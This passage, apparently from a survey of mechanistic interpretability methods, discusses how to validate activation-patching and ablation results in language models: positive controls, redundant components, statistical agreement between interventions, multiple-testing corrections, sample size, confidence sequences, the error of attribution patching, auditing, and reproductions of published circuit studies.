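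Allan Franklin argued that calibration lets physicists check an instrument without relying on the interpretation of the disputed result (recounted in Perovic, 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). A positive control does the same for an intervention. If ablation detects known effects of the predicted size in similar heads, a defender of the claim can no longer say that ablation never works. Advance predictions also help, because a researcher who has already agreed what ablation should show can't easily call it unsuitable afterwards.

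The reply depends on the positive control being sound, which can be in doubt. The control in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* was to ablate the direction that most increases the logit of a feature's token. This should harm the prediction of that token more than other predictions, and it did in both layers of the smaller model. In layer 8 of the larger model, it had the opposite effect in 93% of cases, and the test detected only 7% of the control directions.

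The test at that layer is void under the decision table, but it supported 42% of the selected features there and only 2% of their matched controls. It could evidently detect some effects, so the fault was probably in the control directions. The researchers limited their sensitivity estimate to the two layers where those directions behaved as intended, and found that the test detected 90% of them. They note that the estimate depends on this choice, because they used the same score to select the layers and to define detection.

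A control must also resemble the case under test. Quirke's controls did not meet this requirement, because they did not test the transfer method on attention heads. Tracr models have known circuits, but their components interact much less than those of trained networks. For a trained language model, nobody has an independent record of which head does what, so the researcher must argue that the control is similar enough. Collins's regress still applies to that argument, though in a much narrower form than "the intervention can always be blamed".

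A defender can still blame the second intervention if that explanation makes a new prediction. For example, if self-repair hid the effect of ablating head 9.9, holding the later heads at their original outputs should reveal the effect. If it doesn't, the defender needs another explanation that can be tested, because a claim defended only by untested explanations no longer predicts anything about the network.

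### Does requiring agreement reject true claims about redundant components?

The opposite objection is that the design is too strict. Khemais proved that patching one component can change an answer even when ablating any single component does not. Real heads can behave similarly. On IOI, denoising head 9.6 has a large effect, but noising it slightly improves the answer. A rule requiring both interventions to show that a head helps would therefore reject 9.6, which is a Name Mover Head.

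Under Long's standard, if either of two circuits can produce the behaviour alone, both fail the necessity test, because ablating one leaves the behaviour intact. Long says that several redundant circuits may all pass, but that can happen only if the redundancy is partial.

The six-step design avoids this because it requires each result to match its own prediction, and the predictions can differ. If heads $a$ and $b$ in a circuit $C$ can replace each other, ablating either one should do little, while ablating both should do a lot of damage. *Construct Validity* writes this in terms of the circuit's faithfulness $F$:

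$$F(C \setminus \{a\}) \approx F(C), \qquad F(C \setminus \{b\}) \approx F(C), \qquad F(C \setminus \{a, b\}) \ll F(C)$$

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in mice with the same logic. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and help restore the other.

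Redundancy is a convenient excuse if a researcher thinks of it only after an ablation fails. For it to count as a prediction, the researcher has to name the backup components and specify how much damage a joint ablation should do. That damage must exceed the damage from ablating random sets of the same size, since removing enough heads will break any network.

Finding the backups can take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Searching them all brings back the selection problem, so the researcher should look for backups on one set of prompts and test them on another. Even a complete search of the pairs can't rule out a larger group that shares the function. The researcher therefore needs to set a maximum group size in advance, and to drop the redundancy claim if no group up to that size passes.

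## How should agreement between interventions be measured?

Two interventions on the same component almost never give exactly the same number, so a researcher needs a rule for how close the results must be. Before applying the rule, the researcher has to combine each intervention's results from many prompts into a single number, and this step alone can change whether the two interventions count as agreeing.

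### Averaging the recovered fraction

The recovered fraction has the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs as its denominator, so one prompt pair with a small gap can distort an average.

| | Gap | Patch effect | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The mean of the two fractions is 1.25, which suggests that the patch more than restores the clean behaviour. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap gives only 0.57. The mean of the fractions weights both pairs equally, even though the model barely distinguishes the two prompts in pair 2. The ratio of the means weights each pair by its gap, so it measures how much of the total gap the patch closes. It is also much steadier, since raising the effect on pair 2 by 0.1 would raise the mean of the fractions by 0.25 but the ratio of the means by only about 0.02.

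Other summaries give different values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* clips each fraction to lie between 0 and 1 before averaging, which gives 0.75 here. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses the geometric mean for a similar ratio, which would give 1 here. The geometric mean relies on logarithms, so it suits that paper's ratio, which can't be negative, but it fails when a recovered fraction is negative.

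Clipping limits the damage from small gaps but hides harmful effects. If a patch recovers 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its mean effect is zero, but clipping the negative values to zero raises the mean to 0.25. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this kind of problem in their patching experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Because their gaps varied between prompts and could differ in sign, and because they clipped the fractions, a lower average in one group of prompts did not show that the patched activations mattered less there. They also set the fraction to zero whenever the gap was smaller than 0.000001, which prevents division by zero but does not affect prompts with a gap of 0.2.

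A safer report gives the mean effect in logits next to the ratio of the means. The experimenter can bootstrap an interval for the ratio by drawing prompt pairs at random with replacement, recomputing both means and their ratio, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios form the interval.

### Two significant effects are not agreement

Suppose that, over 100 prompt pairs, a head has a mean effect of 0.62 logits under patching and 0.18 under ablation, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs. The standard error of each mean is then 0.05, so both effects are clearly above zero. This shows that the head matters under both interventions, but not that the interventions agree on how much it matters.

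To compare the sizes of the two effects, the experimenter subtracts one from the other for each prompt pair and averages the differences. The mean difference here is 0.44. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is $0.45/\sqrt{100} = 0.045$ and the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.53, so the effects clearly differ in size. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 0.30 to 0.58. Prompts that respond strongly to one intervention often respond strongly to the other, and subtracting within pairs removes this shared variation.

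Researchers can also wrongly infer disagreement when one effect is significant and the other is not. For example, an effect of 0.12 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.22 is significant, while an effect of 0.08 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.18 is not. The two effects differ by only 0.04, which is no evidence of disagreement.

A difference that isn't significant doesn't establish agreement either, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on agreement instead. *Multiple testing* (2026), a reference text, states the two hypotheses as

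$$H_0: |\mu_A - \mu_B| \ge \Delta \qquad \text{versus} \qquad H_1: |\mu_A - \mu_B| < \Delta$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two mean effects and $\Delta$ is the largest difference the researcher considers negligible. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is below $\Delta$ and above $-\Delta$. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

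Suppose two other interventions differ by 0.05 logits, again with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the margin is 0.1. With 100 prompt pairs, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12, so the test can't establish equivalence. With 400 pairs, it runs from 0.01 to 0.09, and the effects count as equivalent. The 95% interval also excludes zero, so the effects are detectably different but close enough for the researcher's purpose.

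The conclusion of an equivalence test depends on its margin, which should be set before the test and based on how the result will be used. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe across ten models with a margin of 0.03, twice the tolerance it had measured for differences between layers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margins that its data would satisfy. It used them as bounds on how large an effect could be and did not declare equivalence.

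An equivalence test can't establish agreement if its margin is wider than the original effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) makes this point about language models that simulate human experiments. If people respond only slightly to a treatment, a simulation that does not respond at all can pass the test. Similarly, if patching a head has an effect of 0.08 and the margin is 0.1, an ablation with no effect can count as agreeing. The researcher should therefore require both that each effect reach its own minimum size and that the difference between them be small.

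It is also wrong to predict equal effects for many pairs of interventions. In Khemais's additive model, patching and ablation measure different quantities, so a difference of 0.44 might be what the claim implies. Equivalence tests are most useful when theory predicts the same value, as it does for a patch and a weight edit that remove the same directions. They are also useful for testing the claim that a component's effect adds to everything else in the network, because the paired difference between noising and denoising is the interaction effect, and an equivalence test can check whether it is negligible.

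### What looser measures miss

When the effects should differ in size, a researcher can compare only their signs, which requires defining the effects consistently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* subtracts the clean result from the patched one when it patches high-count values into low-count prompts, and the patched result from the clean one when it patches in the other direction. A positive value therefore always means that the output moved towards the prompt that supplied the activation.

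Sign agreement is weak evidence by itself, since two interventions whose measured effects are pure noise will agree in sign about half the time. You, Jia and colleagues (2026) used a stricter criterion in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They studied how models decide whether to answer a question or consult an expert at a cost, and patched activations between prompts that differed in the cost or its wording. After they subtracted the effect of a random disturbance of the same size, patches in both directions had to shift the decision as predicted, with intervals that excluded zero and significance after correction for 72 tests. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 passed. This criterion doesn't compare effect sizes between directions, so a patch that worked ten times better in one direction could still pass.

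Rank correlation compares the order of many components, and components with almost no effect can dominate it. The table gives invented effects for five heads.

| Head | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two interventions agree about every head that matters, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.6 because heads C and E swap ranks. The Pearson correlation, which uses the effects rather than their ranks, is 0.997. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-70B when it compared exact patching with a gradient-based approximation. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, the Spearman correlation was 0.60, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads.

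High correlations can be just as misleading. Both correlations would be 1 if every ablation effect were a tenth of the matching patching effect. They would also be 1 if every ablation effect were 3 logits lower than the matching patching effect, which would make all five heads in the table look harmful.

| Measure | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | Both effects have the predicted direction | Any difference in size |
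| Spearman correlation | Components have the same order | Differences in size or sign, and agreement about the few components that matter |
| Pearson correlation | Effects lie along a straight line | A constant multiple or offset, and disagreement about small effects |
| Overlap of the top components | Both interventions select the same list | Order and size within the list, and everything below the cut-off |
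| Equivalence of paired differences | The mean effects are nearly equal | Differences that cancel between prompts |

The mean difference between two interventions can be zero even when they disagree on every prompt. This happens if patching has an effect 1 logit larger than ablation on half the prompts and 1 logit smaller on the rest. Plotting the difference for each prompt would reveal the disagreement.

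### Choosing a site from hundreds of tests

Patching studies often scan many locations and then report the best. A scan of 32 layers by 10 token positions involves 320 tests, and about 16 of them will be significant at the 0.05 level even if no location has any effect.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each location's p-value must be at most $0.05/320 \approx 0.00016$. Holm's method is slightly less strict, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/320, the next with 0.05/319 and so on, and stopping at the first failure. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, which suits a scan meant to produce a shortlist.

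A test that compares the data with random reshuffles needs more of them to meet a stricter threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is usually 1 divided by one more than the number of reshuffles. You et al. used 2,000 reshuffles, so their smallest possible p-value was about 0.0005, below Holm's first threshold of 0.0007 for their 72 tests. With 1,000 reshuffles, no result could have passed. A scan of 320 locations would need at least 6,399.

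Requiring a second intervention to succeed also reduces false positives, though by less than it would if the two tests' errors were independent. With independent errors, about $320 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.8$ locations would pass both tests by chance. But tests on the same prompts share some of their errors, and a location that any disturbance affects may pass both. A location with a real effect under the original intervention still has a 5% chance of passing the second test by luck.

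Even after the researcher corrects the significance threshold, the measured effect at the chosen location can be too large. If 320 locations have no effect and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05 logits, the largest measured effect will typically be about 0.15 logits. The researcher therefore still has to test the chosen location on new prompts.

Li and colleagues took questions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly and added a statement to the prompt that a professor favoured a wrong option. They compared 33 cases where the model switched to that option with 33 matched controls where it did not. In each case, they patched activations from the run without the professor's opinion into the run with it, at 144 locations (six layers at each of the last 24 token positions). They looked for locations where the patch restored the correct answer more in the switched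 cases than in the controls.

The difference was positive in the scan, but patching the selected locations together gave a negative difference, and did so again on held-out cases. The scan is therefore poor evidence that those locations carry the professor's influence. The negative results don't rule out that possibility, because of the clipping and uneven gaps.

With only 33 cases, setting aside a separate test set leaves little data for choosing locations or for testing them. Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the data. The experimenter could split the cases into three groups of 11, choose the locations using two groups, test them on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. Every case then contributes to the final estimate, but only at locations chosen without it.

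Cross-fitting works only if every choice is made outside the test group. One of Li and colleagues' tests chose candidate layers this way but still picked the best layer and position within each case, which lets chance affect the result. In their held-out test, one control appeared in more than one group, so the groups were not fully independent. The search may also select different locations for different groups, in which case a positive result supports the search procedure more directly than it supports a claim about any one location.

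*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) split its items 200 times, each time choosing the layer and token positions on one set and testing them on the rest. This guards against one lucky split, but every split reuses the same items, so the 200 results are not independent experiments.

Researchers who pick the layer with the largest effect separately for each intervention may end up comparing two different components. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, found that for one head number, ablation had its largest effect at layer 0 and patching at layer 6.

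### How many prompts are enough?

A researcher can generate thousands of IOI sentences from a few templates by changing the names and places. Because these sentences share their wording, their results tend to be similar, and each additional sentence adds less information than one with a new structure.

The standard correction for this uses the correlation $\rho$ between results from the same template. With $m$ prompts per template, the effective number of independent prompts is

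$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a study uses 500 prompts, 50 from each of ten templates, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective number of independent prompts is $500/10.8 \approx 46$. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, an interval that ignores the templates would extend 0.04 either side of the mean, but it should extend about 0.13. Filling the same templates with more names barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 50 with ten templates and this correlation.

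To account for this, the experimenter can bootstrap whole templates instead of individual prompts, keeping each prompt's results under both interventions together. With very few templates, even this interval is unreliable, and the only real remedy is to write more templates. Whether to resample templates or prompts depends on the claim. Differences between templates are a source of uncertainty if the claim covers IOI sentences in general, but not if it covers only the ten templates and the experimenter samples evenly from them.

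*The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of how to organise AI systems' work, follows the same principle outside interpretability. It ran its equivalence test on 40 differences, one for each task, instead of treating every run as independent.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used patching to study how models that process images and text track which object is to the left of or above another. To check their sample size, they increased the number of prompt pairs per condition from 50 to 100 where possible and compared the largest effect in each of 132 conditions. The median change was 0.010 on a probability scale. Of the 119 conditions they could test, five showed a significant difference, compared with about six expected by chance, and none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

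This is good evidence that 50 pairs were enough for most of the study's conclusions, but not for every estimate, since one effect changed by 0.234. The changes were largest when the researchers patched only the tokens covering an object, with medians of 0.044 and 0.061 in two models, compared with 0.005 and 0.012 when they patched a whole strip of the image. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on the experiment, even within one study.

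Cui and colleagues also report that the 95% intervals for 50 and 100 pairs overlapped in 129 of the 132 conditions. This overlap is weaker evidence that the two sample sizes agree than it seems, because many of the larger samples contained the original 50 pairs and because overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. Where possible, they compared the original 50 pairs with the newly added ones, which is more informative.

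### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Experimenters often watch the results arrive and stop when the average looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one check, so the chance of at least one miss grows with repeated checks.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. The experimenter can therefore check the interval after every prompt and stop at any time.

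The simpler of its two constructions divides the permitted error $\delta$, here 0.05, among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, the interval after $n$ prompts extends either side of the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total chance of an error stays below 5% however often the experimenter checks. After 2,000 prompts, $b_n$ is 0.070, whereas the same type of interval would extend only 0.030 if the experimenter had committed to checking once.

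The other construction gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In it, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a proposed value $m$ for the true mean. Before seeing each score $Y$, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda$. The score then multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore rule out $m$ if the gambler reaches 20. For example, with $m = 0.5$, a stake of 0.5 and every score equal to 0.9, the money grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and passes 20 after 17 prompts.

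The preprint applied both constructions to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, using denoising, to certify that the mean clipped recovered fraction exceeded a threshold. For a circuit of 13 heads, the estimated mean was 0.972. The betting method certified a mean of at least 0.90 after 102 prompts, while the simpler method needed 1,875. In a separate check on an image classifier, the experimenter looked at the data after every ten results. Over 500 runs, the betting method's 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

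The guarantee assumes that each input is drawn independently from a stated distribution. The interventions must also come from a stated distribution, but the experimenter can sample likely failures more often as the test proceeds. This requires choosing the sampling probabilities before seeing the next score, keeping some chance of drawing every intervention in the original distribution, and reweighting the results. The score must have fixed limits, which is why the preprint clips the recovered fraction. If experimenters scan $K$ components, they must divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally, allowing $\delta/K$ for each.

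A certificate applies only to the stated mix of interventions. In a test on a compressed image classifier, the experimenter swapped internal values between images and checked whether the compressed network still gave the same answer as the original. Agreement was 98.4% when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A cross-mechanism test therefore needs separate certificates for patching and ablation, because a single certificate for a mix of the two could hide a failure, as Long's combined score can. An experimenter can also run both interventions on the same prompts and build a confidence sequence for the paired difference.

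The preprint states that a certificate concerns how accurate the estimate is, not what the estimate means. The misleading diagonal in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network would easily qualify for a certificate, because patching along it works every time.

### How much do circuits vary without a change of intervention?

Two interventions may select different circuits because of something other than the intervention, such as the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much circuits change when only the sample of prompts changes. It studied IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

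In GPT-2 small, it was feasible to patch every connection exactly, and a connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The average can still be reliable despite this variation, since a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean over 100 independent prompts. The larger problem is that circuit-finding methods keep some connections and discard the rest, so a small change in a connection's average effect can move it across the cut-off.

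Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a circuit for each. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap of 0.799, but that average excludes subject–verb agreement, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

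They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 0.8. This average overlap is also a baseline for a cross-mechanism test. If repeated runs with the same intervention overlap by 0.56, an overlap of 0.50 between circuits found with two different interventions is hardly evidence that the choice of intervention matters.

They also changed the settings but kept the prompts fixed. The table compares three circuits for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model with a circuit of 28 connections found using mean ablation. The number of shared connections follows from the published sizes and overlaps.

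| Change in settings | Connections | Overlap | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the corrupted prompt instead of means | 16 | 0.571 | 16 |
| A separate mean for each token position | 33 | 0.298 | 14 |
| Values from the corrupted prompt, and medians instead of sums to combine scores | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |

The smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, although an overlap of 0.571 looks like substantial disagreement. Changing the replacement value changed how many connections passed the cut-off, but all 16 in the smaller circuit passed under both values. In the other two rows, the circuits differ in which connections they include, not only in how many. Researchers should therefore report how much of the smaller circuit the larger one contains, as well as the overlap.

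The evidence is limited because the exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small and all three tasks follow simple linguistic rules. Several of the IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned model also have only six or seven connections, so a difference of one or two changes the overlap substantially.

### When gradients replace exact patches

Patching every component separately is expensive in a large model, so many studies use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If $M(a)$ is the output measure as a function of activation $a$, and the patch changes $a$ by $\delta$, the estimate is

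$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient estimate is exact only if the output is linear in the activation. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$ and we patch the activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Patching back from 3 to 1 has a true effect of −8, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$. The true effects are the same size in both directions, but the estimates differ in size by a factor of three, which a researcher could mistake for a disagreement between denoising and noising.

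The approximation can also produce false agreement. Estimating zero, mean and resample ablation from the same clean run multiplies the same gradient by three different values of $\delta$, so any error in the gradient affects all three estimates.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a share of the range of true effects. This error ranged from 7% for Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, which helps detect repeated names in IOI, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. A study that screened heads by gradient and tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

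The largest part of the error usually comes from curvature in the rest of the network, which adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ to the effect, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the example above, this term is 4 for the patch from 1 to 3, raising the estimate to the correct value of 8. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, 40% of the components were flagged for scoring above 0.3. They included 89% of the components with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

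Adding the curvature term reduced the error on IOI in GPT-2 small from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps lowered it to 18%.

A gradient approximation to patching that works well in one model may not work well in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the approximation with exact patching in two models that control robots and found Spearman correlations of 0.972 and 0.097. Gradients are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the comparison between interventions should use exact patches, run on prompts that were not used to choose the shortlist.

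## What should an audit of a patching result check and report?

An audit of a patching result checks whether someone outside the original team, working from what the team published, would reach the same verdict.

### Ten steps for auditing activation patching

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten steps for auditing an activation patching study. The table groups them by purpose.

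| Purpose | Steps |
|---|---|
| Establish the claim and gather the materials | 1. Define the target behaviour and the hypotheses. 2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics. |
| Check the set-up | 3. Check the prompts for relevance and for leakage from the test set. 4. Check that the corrupted prompts resemble ordinary inputs and measurably change the behaviour. 5. Check that the metric fits the hypothesis. 6. Check that the size and location of the patches match the causal claim. |
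| Repeat the experiment | 7. Measure the clean and corrupted baselines. 8. Reproduce some of the patching results. |
| Test the conclusion | 9. Vary the metric, corruption, seeds and prompts. 10. Review the causal interpretation, look for harmful or redundant components, and document the limitations. |

They illustrate the steps with an invented study of a model that labels patient descriptions as urgent or not urgent. The corruption, baselines and reproduction all pass, but the study scored its patches only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors score them by the logit difference between the two labels instead, several components the study called important have little effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails. A patch can raise the probability of "urgent" without changing the logit difference if the patched component affects only whether the model gives a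 label at all, because both labels then become more likely at the expense of other words.

The list is not enough for a cross-mechanism test. Step 9 does not vary the operation, so a claim could pass all ten steps with only one type of patch. Step 1 includes hypotheses but not the effect that each intervention should have, and no step covers which result would count against the claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues do recommend testing explanations under several ablations and reporting the operators and thresholds. An auditor could add a second intervention to step 9 and, in step 1, include a prediction and a failure criterion for each intervention.

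Lan and colleagues mainly argue that review should continue after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, until a third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. They propose a shared platform where researchers would attach replications, negative results and comments to particular claims, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines that the community can revise. One of their examples is a forum comment in which a researcher reported re-testing the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, which resamples activations wherever a hypothesis implies that doing so should not matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but someone who read only the paper would not know this.

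They have not yet tested the platform, and it would depend on researchers giving their time to work that brings little prestige. They have built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation for ten kinds of evidence. In a toy explanation of the IOI circuit, it found eight and marked two as missing, including repeated runs with different seeds. This kind of tool can check whether a paper reports a control, but not whether the control worked.

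Readers should be able to check the audit too. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It rated ten papers and released the source passages and reasons for each rating, so a reader can dispute one rating without repeating the whole audit.

### A depth effect that came from blank spaces

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, audited a common way of finding which layers a task depends on. The experimenter disturbs either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measures the fall in accuracy, $D$, on two collections of text. Here the collections were worked solutions to school maths problems and encyclopedia prose. The result is

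$$[D_{\text{early}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{early}}(\text{prose})] - [D_{\text{late}}(\text{maths}) - D_{\text{late}}(\text{prose})]$$

The researchers found a positive value in all five models they tested, which seems to show that the early layers specialise in mathematics. They moved each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average over the same collection, then scored the model's top prediction for the token three places beyond the visible text. The result looked different when split by the type of token the model had to predict.

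| Tokens scored | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Blank spaces only | **+0.518** | **+0.822** | **+0.716** |
| All except blank spaces | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the correct token was. Accuracy on spaces, the most common target in that text, therefore rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This rise counted as negative damage from the late disturbance, which made the whole expression positive without any specialisation in the early layers.

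Several standard controls would not have revealed this. The overall effect stayed positive when the researchers equalised the size of the disturbance between the two collections, when they separated easy problems from hard ones, and when they used base models. The target tokens still differ between the two collections under all of these controls, and also when the experiment is repeated on another model.

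Changing the intervention would have revealed that the claim depends on the replacement value. When the researchers moved each output towards its value on another text from the same collection, instead of towards the average, the overall effect shrank to less than 0.001 in all three models, and every interval included zero. They needed to split the effect by token type to explain why.

The second intervention could also mislead. With ordinary next-token prediction, it had a small positive effect on content words in five models (0.009 to 0.015), but the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all five after the researchers corrected for a difference in baseline accuracy. The undisturbed models predicted far more of these words correctly in the maths text than in the prose (88% compared with 39% in Qwen2.5-7B). The intervention mainly destroys correct predictions, and destroys more of them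 in the early layers, so it had more correct predictions to destroy in the maths text. Without the correction, the result looks like independent support for early specialisation, when in fact the two interventions appeared to support that claim because of two different faults in how the experiment compared the texts.

The source of the replacement values also mattered. The researchers partly replaced the early layers' outputs in Qwen2.5-7B with outputs from a second text and measured the log-probability of content words. The patch damaged maths more than prose when the second text came from the same collection, but less when it came from the opposite collection.

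Li and colleagues describe their methods in detail and use public models and texts, so an outsider could rebuild the experiment. But their preprint does not include the scripts or result files, so an outsider could not recompute the published figures from the original results.

### Reporting a failed test

In the single-author preprint *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) set pass criteria for patching experiments in advance and reported a failure. Xun trained transformers with about 26 million parameters on artificial worlds where raising X raises Y, but a hidden cause makes the two negatively correlated. A model that saw both passive observations and experimental results got the direction of the effect wrong in 19 of 50 worlds, while a model that saw only experimental results got it wrong in four.

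To find the activations responsible, Xun took worlds that the first model got wrong and patched in activations from a run where the observations were all zeros. The first test patched all the observation positions, one layer at a time. It passed, with recovered fractions of 1.01 to 1.04 in the first four layers, compared with at most 0.21 for the other positions. A second training run gave similar results.

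In the second test, Xun checked whether a few components carry the effect. Xun chose eight attention heads and MLPs using one set of worlds and tested them on another, where the recovered fraction was only 0.20, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.67. The reverse patch recovered 0.14. Xun reports that the test failed. Xun also discloses one change to the plan, made before any of the main data existed, and a baseline in which three random heads reached a recovered fraction of about 0.4 in absolute value. Since only eight held-out worlds were usable, the failure does not rule out a small circuit.

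Xun claims that the activations at the observation positions are sufficient to restore the correct response, not that they are necessary. Sufficiency shows less than it seems to in the earliest layers, because little information from the observations has reached other positions by then, so patching the observation positions is almost the same as editing the prompt. The abstract places the effect in the middle layers, but patching worked in the first seven of the eight layers. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because Xun reports every layer.

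*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used a stricter procedure. Before each measurement, the researchers archived the thresholds and a written conclusion for every possible outcome, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper reports all three first-stage tests, all of which failed. The hash alone does not show when the researchers wrote the file. Outsiders can confirm that only if someone else holds a dated copy.

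### What carried over in a reproduction

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They found that a few attention heads largely determine whether the model answers "Google" or "Apple". Multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small from 4% to 50%.

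Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found that its main results held in the two original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Attention layers contributed more than MLPs to the choice of answer, and a few heads accounted for most of that contribution. The intervention on GPT-2 small again had a large effect, raising the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

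Other findings did not carry over:

- **Another model.** In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent interventions raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the work is spread over more heads in this model, or the method for choosing heads picked the wrong ones.
- **Other subjects.** In GPT-2 small, the intervention made the fact win mainly on prompts about products and technology. Many of these contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subject areas, the false answer still won.
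- **The description of the data.** The original paper said that the models completed every prompt correctly without the false statement. For GPT-2 small, this was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts.

The reproduction's own figures need care too. When the researchers rephrased the prompts as questions, the intervention appeared to raise factual answers from 50% to 94%. But the 94% figure leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, because the model gave neither answer on them. Including them lowers the figure to 64%.

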